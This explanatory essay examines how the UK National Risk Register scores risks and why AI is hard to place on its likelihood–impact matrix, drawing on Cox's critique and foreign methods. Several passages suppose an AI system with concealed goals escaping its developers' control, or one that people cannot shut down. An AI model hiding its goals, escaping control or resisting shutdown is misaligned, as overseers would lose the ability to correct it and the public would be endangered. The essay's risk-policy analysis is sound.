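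The percentage is the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in a set period, as the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* explains. That period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for malicious risks such as cyber attacks, because malicious threats can change faster. Two dots in the same row or column can therefore refer to different periods. Suppose an accident and an attack each have a 2% chance of happening in any year. Their likelihoods on the matrix are

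Accident, five years: 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Attack, two years: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%

The accident appears one band higher than the attack, although the two are equally likely in a given year. This would make AI awkward to score. If an AI system with concealed goals escaped its developers' control, officials could treat the event as a technical failure or a hostile act, and that choice alone could move it by a band.

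Ministers don't always describe the scores accurately. In *Climate Change*, a written answer to Parliament, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis (2025) called the register's risks events "likely to occur over the next two-five years". On the probability yardstick, "likely" means 55–75%, but the register's highest band starts at 25%, so most of its scenarios are unlikely in the ordinary sense.

The register can also show a range. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 edition gives a digital outage a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. Each range spans three bands, so together they cover nine of the 25 cells. The guide's matrix shows the same risk in only one cell, for 5–25% likelihood and significant impact, alongside severe space weather and heavy snow. Readers who look only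 at the matrix can't tell that officials were much less sure than one cell implies.

### AI in the register since 2023

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) classed AI as a chronic risk and did not score it, placing it with other chronic risks in a short section after the matrix. That edition scored only acute risks, which are discrete events that call for an emergency response, whereas the 2020 edition had also scored some long-running problems, such as antimicrobial resistance, according to Professional Security's *UK risk register digest*. Officials completed the classified assessment behind the 2023 edition in 2022, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that same year.

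The January 2025 edition kept AI among the chronic risks. In July 2025 the UK government published the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, its first full assessment of such risks. It has separate entries for 26 risks, including AI, climate change, antimicrobial resistance and changes in cyber threats.

In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the technology department's own AI risk register includes such scenarios. He did not say whether the next register would, and he gave no likelihood or impact for them.

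The 2026 register, published in July, added seven risks, according to Defence Online (2026), including a failure of widely used digital systems, disruption to data centres and similar infrastructure, and a cyber attack on water supplies. Officials mentioned AI as a reason for some of the changes, and the minister presenting the register warned Parliament that criminals could turn AI into a weapon, as the UK Defence Journal reported. But none of the additions the guide describes is an AI system escaping control, and AI itself remains a chronic risk without a score.

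AI can still affect the scores of other risks. The UK government requires departments to show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI make acute events worse. A department that thinks AI has made a cyber attack more likely can raise the attack's likelihood score. Readers see the new score but not how much of it is due to AI, and often the score won't change because each one covers a range of probabilities. If AI raised the chance of an attack from 6% to 18%, the score would stay the same, whereas a much smaller rise, from 4% to 6%, would increase it.

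### The AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis

Officials decided that chronic risks needed a new method because their "systemic and enduring nature" makes probability-based assessments less effective. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, drew on existing government scenarios and mapped how the risks affect each other. The resulting AI assessment is four pages long and covers current evidence, vulnerabilities, remedies, benefits and possible futures.

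This format has advantages. The entry's map links AI to cyber attacks, fraud, disinformation, organised crime, and chemical and biological weapons. A single dot for AI would have hidden these routes, which a minister needs to know to reduce the harm. Officials also avoided inventing a probability for "impacts from use and capability" of AI. Any such figure would have been meaningless because the category is so broad and some of these impacts have already happened.

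But the entry is weakest where a number was available. Officials wrote that the compute used to train AI models "is currently doubling every 3-4 months", and repeated the claim in a large-print highlight. Their source is a government review from 2023. They did not give the period of data behind the figure or the kind of models it covers. Over five years, it implies growth of between

2^(60/4) ≈ 33,000 times and 2^(60/3) ≈ 1,000,000 times

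The International AI Safety Report, published six months earlier, in January 2025, with the UK's backing, used a doubling time of six months, which gives growth of about 1,000 times over the same period. The range "3-4 months" excludes that rate, even though it looks like an error bar. It is close to the fastest of the earlier estimates that Sevilla and colleagues listed in 2022, a doubling every 3.4 months.

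The outlook is too vague to be proved wrong. Its headings, "short-term" and "longer-term", have no dates, and every prediction is hedged with "could" or "may". For instance, open-source models "could" help less skilled attackers, and competition between countries "may" lead to an AI arms race. Elsewhere in the entry, officials called AI "likely" to bring huge productivity gains. They give no evidence about the relative likelihood of the benefits and harms, but a reader could reasonably conclude from this wording that the benefits are more certain.

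The entry also leaves out loss of control. It mentions that AI may advance faster than safety measures, but every specific danger it lists involves misuse, bias, job losses or another effect of people using AI. The technology department evidently considered loss of control serious enough to write scenarios about it, but the published analysis does not mention them.

Without scores, readers can't compare AI with other risks. A local official who has money for one exercise can see that the government rates a pandemic as catastrophic with a likelihood of 5–25%, but has no equivalent rating for anything AI might do. Outside experts also have no specific estimate to challenge. If the government had put the likelihood of a loss-of-control event at under 0.2%, experts who thought 5% more realistic could have objected and asked for the reasoning.

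The *Chronic Risks Analysis* is also updated more slowly than the register. The register had new editions in January 2025 and July 2026, while ministers promised a new analysis only before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The compute figure was already two years old when the first analysis came out.

### Why a trend is hard to place on the matrix

The lack of a base rate for AI catastrophes, one of the usual reasons for leaving AI off the matrix, is a weaker reason than it looks. The 2026 matrix includes a nuclear strike between other countries caused by miscalculation, which has never happened, and a pandemic from a pathogen that nobody has identified. Officials evidently think they can make usable estimates for both. They have more history to draw on for these risks, including near misses and earlier pandemics, but the difference is one of degree.

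A more serious difficulty is that the likelihood of some AI risks may change a great deal within the five-year window. Suppose the yearly chance of a serious AI accident is 0.5% now and doubles every year. Over five years, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − (0.995 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92) ≈ 15%

If a department assumed the first year's rate would continue, it would get 2.5%, which is one band too low. The chance over the first two years is only 1.5%, because most of the danger comes later. The matrix has no arrow or second dot to distinguish a danger that is rising steeply from one that has been at 15% for decades. A minister might handle the two very differently, because delaying precautions against the rising danger for two years would mean missing the cheapest time to act.

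The window also excludes later risks. If officials thought a dangerous kind of AI would probably arrive in seven years, they could correctly give it a very low five-year likelihood and place it in the bottom band. By the time it entered the window, it might be too late to complete some of the slowest precautions, such as building secure data centres or negotiating treaties.

The UK government once had a way of scoring trends. Its guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, told departments to write the worst-case scenario for a chronic risk, such as modern slavery or child sexual abuse, as an increase or decrease in the risk over a set period. An equivalent for AI might be that, within two years, AI systems can complete month-long software tasks at a 50% success rate. Starting from METR's estimate of 12 hours in February 2026, that takes 3.8 doublings, or about 25 months at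 METR's long-run rate and 11 months at the rate since 2024. AI systems would miss the two-year mark by about a month at the long-run rate and beat it by about a year at the more recent one, so a department would have to decide how much weight to give each rate.

Such a scenario would measure AI's capability rather than the harm it does, so its impact score would be hard to justify. The government already avoids this problem for other chronic risks by scoring the events a trend makes more likely instead of the trend itself. For example, the matrix includes heatwaves and floods but not climate change. For AI, the equivalent would be one or two specific emergencies, such as a company losing control of a system that has access to critical infrastructure.

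### Three experts and one dot

If officials did write a loss-of-control scenario, they would have to turn several opinions into one position. If three experts put its likelihood over five years at 0.1%, 3% and 30%, their estimates would fall in the lowest, middle and highest of the five bands.

The median is 3%, which puts the dot in the 1–5% band. The mean is

(0.1 + 3 + 30) / 3 ≈ 11%

which puts it in the 5–25% band, where none of the experts would have placed it.

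Both the mean and the median are defensible. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean gives the correct expected damage, and a one-in-three chance that the danger is 30% adds a lot to it. The median protects the score from one person with an extreme view. If the third expert said 90% instead of 30%, the mean would rise to 31%, enough for the top band, while the median would stay at 3%. But the median would also stay at 3% if the third expert had said 4%, so a panel with one alarmed expert would produce the same dot as a panel in which nobody is very worried.

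The choice between the mean and the median can decide policy. A precaution that costs £1 billion and would prevent £20 billion of damage is worth buying if the chance of that damage is above 5%. Only the mean is above that threshold. An official who sees only the dot won't know that the decision depends on how someone combined three numbers.

The panel should find out why the experts' estimates differ before combining them. The third expert may have a milder event in mind, or may expect weaker safeguards. If the experts still disagree after agreeing on the scenario and the safeguards, officials could draw a bar across all five bands and mark the median on it. Ministers would then see that expert opinion can't yet settle the question, though such a wide bar may look useless. The register already uses a wide range for digital outages, so this would need no new method.

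One dot can also combine several different events. The Record pointed out that the 2023 register grouped all cyber attacks together, even though one of them would shut down the national electricity transmission system and cut power to everyone without a backup generator. One position can't represent both that attack and an attack on a single organisation.

### How a matrix can rank risks in the wrong order

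The best-known criticism of risk matrices is by the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he showed that they can rate a smaller risk higher than a larger one, if the size of a risk is its likelihood multiplied by its impact.

A risk can rank lower than another on the matrix and still have more expected deaths, because each cell covers a wide range of values. Suppose that "significant" impact covers 200 to 1,000 deaths and that two likelihood bands meet at 1%. One risk has a 1.1% likelihood and would kill 210 people, and another has a 0.9% likelihood and would kill 900. Both have the same impact score, but the first ranks higher because it falls in a higher likelihood band. The first has about 2.3 expected deaths (0.011 × 210), while the second has 8.1 (0.009 × 900), three and a half times as many.

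Cox also found a case in which a matrix gets the order wrong throughout, not only near the edges of cells. He took a matrix of four cells, with likelihood and impact each running from 0 to 1. A risk is "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if just one is above it. He then considered risks whose likelihood and impact add up to 0.75, so that worse events are rarer. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and an impact of 0.40 is "low", and its size (likelihood times impact) is 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.65 and an impact of 0.10 is "medium", but its size is only 0.065. Every "medium" risk on that line is smaller than every "low" one, so someone choosing at random would do better than someone following the matrix.

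Worse disasters tend to be rarer, though real risks don't fall exactly on a line, and this pattern causes the problem with risk matrices. Cox worked out rules for drawing a matrix so that every risk in the top category is at least greater than every risk in the bottom one. These rules don't help much with the risks in between.

For AI, the open-ended levels in the UK's risk matrix matter more than the boundaries between levels. The top impact level has no upper limit, so a national power cut and human extinction would both score 5. The lowest likelihood band has no lower limit above zero, so it doesn't distinguish 0.1% from 0.0001%. The most extreme AI risks, which may combine very low likelihood with very high impact, would fall where both scales are open-ended, and multiplying likelihood by impact means little there.

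Defenders of the matrix reply that it was meant for planning, not for calculating expected deaths. The UK government uses common scales so that people can compare very different threats and set priorities. It also prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as power cuts or a shortage of hospital beds. If a storm and a cyber attack would both cut off the electricity, someone deciding whether to buy generators does not need to know which is the larger risk.

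This is a good defence for most of the register. Estimates for 95 risks will always be rough, and a fivefold band is about as fine as much of the evidence allows. Each department also has to commit to a percentage band, which its expert panel can question. Cox's examples show that officials shouldn't read much into small differences between cells, but a pandemic and a minor wildfire are far enough apart that their order is reliable.

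Planning for shared consequences also covers many of the ways AI could cause harm. Hospitals need the same backup power after an AI-assisted attack as after any other. Such planning works less well for an AI system that people can't shut down, because the response would need powers, technical skills and access to private companies that flood or pandemic plans don't provide. Adding a scenario to the matrix would at least make one department responsible for working out what that response requires.

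### How other governments assess the same risks

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the government to report expert estimates of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, a much longer period than the UK uses, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. For individual threats, it requires these figures and their uncertainties where feasible and credible. RAND, a research organisation, published an assessment under the Act in 2024 that covered AI, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. The assessment treated AI partly as something that could make other catastrophes more likely.

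A 30-year horizon can include dangers that the UK's five-year window excludes, and the condition about credible figures lets experts decline to guess. But the Act requires a new report only every ten years. If the length of tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would double 17 times between reports. Ten years is far too long an interval for AI, though it is reasonable for supervolcanoes, whose frequency geologists can estimate from millions of years of rock.

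The US intelligence agencies publish an annual threat assessment in prose, without a matrix, so it can describe the direction of a trend, which a dot on a matrix can't show. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the March 2026 edition treats AI and quantum computing as central to national security and China as the most prominent competitor. This concerns which country leads in AI. Readers can't use it to compare the danger of an AI accident with that of a pandemic, a comparison the UK's register would have to include.

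Canada's method is closer to the UK's. Experts write scenarios and score the likelihood and impact of each. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* gives an earthquake in Yukon and a wildfire in Quebec as examples. The scenarios include disasters of different magnitudes, whereas the UK normally scores one severe version of each risk. Scoring several magnitudes would suit AI well, because officials might be fairly confident about the chance of an incident that disrupts one company for a week but have almost no idea about the chance of one that disrupts a whole country. If they scored only the worst case, they would have to leave out the estimate they could defend. But each Canadian scenario is a discrete event, so the method doesn't show how fast the danger is growing.

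New Zealand separates acute risks from chronic ones less sharply than the UK does. The prime minister's department, DPMC, keeps a register of 28 national risks that could have serious immediate effects, long-term effects or both. Using a single list makes officials less likely to overlook slow-moving risks, which might otherwise sit in a separate document. But they must then compare different kinds of risk, which the UK split its list to avoid.

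### Reviews of the UK's system

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how badly planning around a single worst-case scenario can fail. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the opening speaker recalled that planners had ranked a pandemic among the highest risks but expected influenza. Officials had told a Lords committee that other governments regarded the UK's assessment as a gold standard. The official advice was that a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths in the UK. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died.

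That committee had published its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, in December 2021. Computer Weekly reported that the committee found the system not rigorous enough to justify the confidence people placed in it. The committee also noted that the government had no plans for its new science and technology bodies to contribute to the risk assessment, although those bodies were meant to look for emerging technologies. According to Professional Security's *Pandemic risk report*, the committee criticised a "secretive and centralised approach" that kept information from the people who needed it. It wanted a chief risk officer, with a dedicated office to produce independent analysis, and much more challenge from outside government.

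The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the Cabinet Office in the same year. It recommended giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness, and exploring uncertainty with several scenarios for each risk. Both changes would make AI easier to include, because likelihood is the part of an AI score that experts disagree on most.

The government accepted part of this criticism. It extended the window for accidents and natural hazards from two years to five and moved chronic risks into a separate process, which led to the 2025 analysis. It also appointed a head of resilience, created a resilience directorate and promised Parliament an annual statement, changes that peers welcomed in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). One speaker asked whether the government had considered an independent body set up by law, like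 the one that scrutinises climate policy. The expert panels provide some outside challenge, but departments are still responsible for the scores.

In July 2024 the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios, assess a wider range of scenarios for each risk, and consider how long-term and short-term risks interact. The July 2026 guide covers these interactions and includes eight scenarios linked to others, but it still describes the method as assessing one reasonable worst case per risk.

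Another Lords committee was harsher in November 2026. It found that the UK was not ready for emergencies that set off other emergencies, and listed malicious AI activity among the possible causes, according to The National's *UK national emergency planning 'out of date, underfunded and untested'* (2026). IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks and Major Crises* reported that existing plans too often deal with one risk at a time. This matters for AI because the government currently divides AI's effects among the scores of many separate risks. If AI made cyber attacks, fraud and disinformation somewhat worse at the same time, each score might stay in its band while the combined danger grew considerably.

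The committee's chair, Baroness Coussins, also told the government to stop being "squeamish" about explaining threats to the public, and cited evidence that candid information reassures people. The government said it would review the recommendations. One way to follow her advice would be to publish the technology department's loss-of-control scenarios, with a likelihood range for each and the reasons experts disagree.
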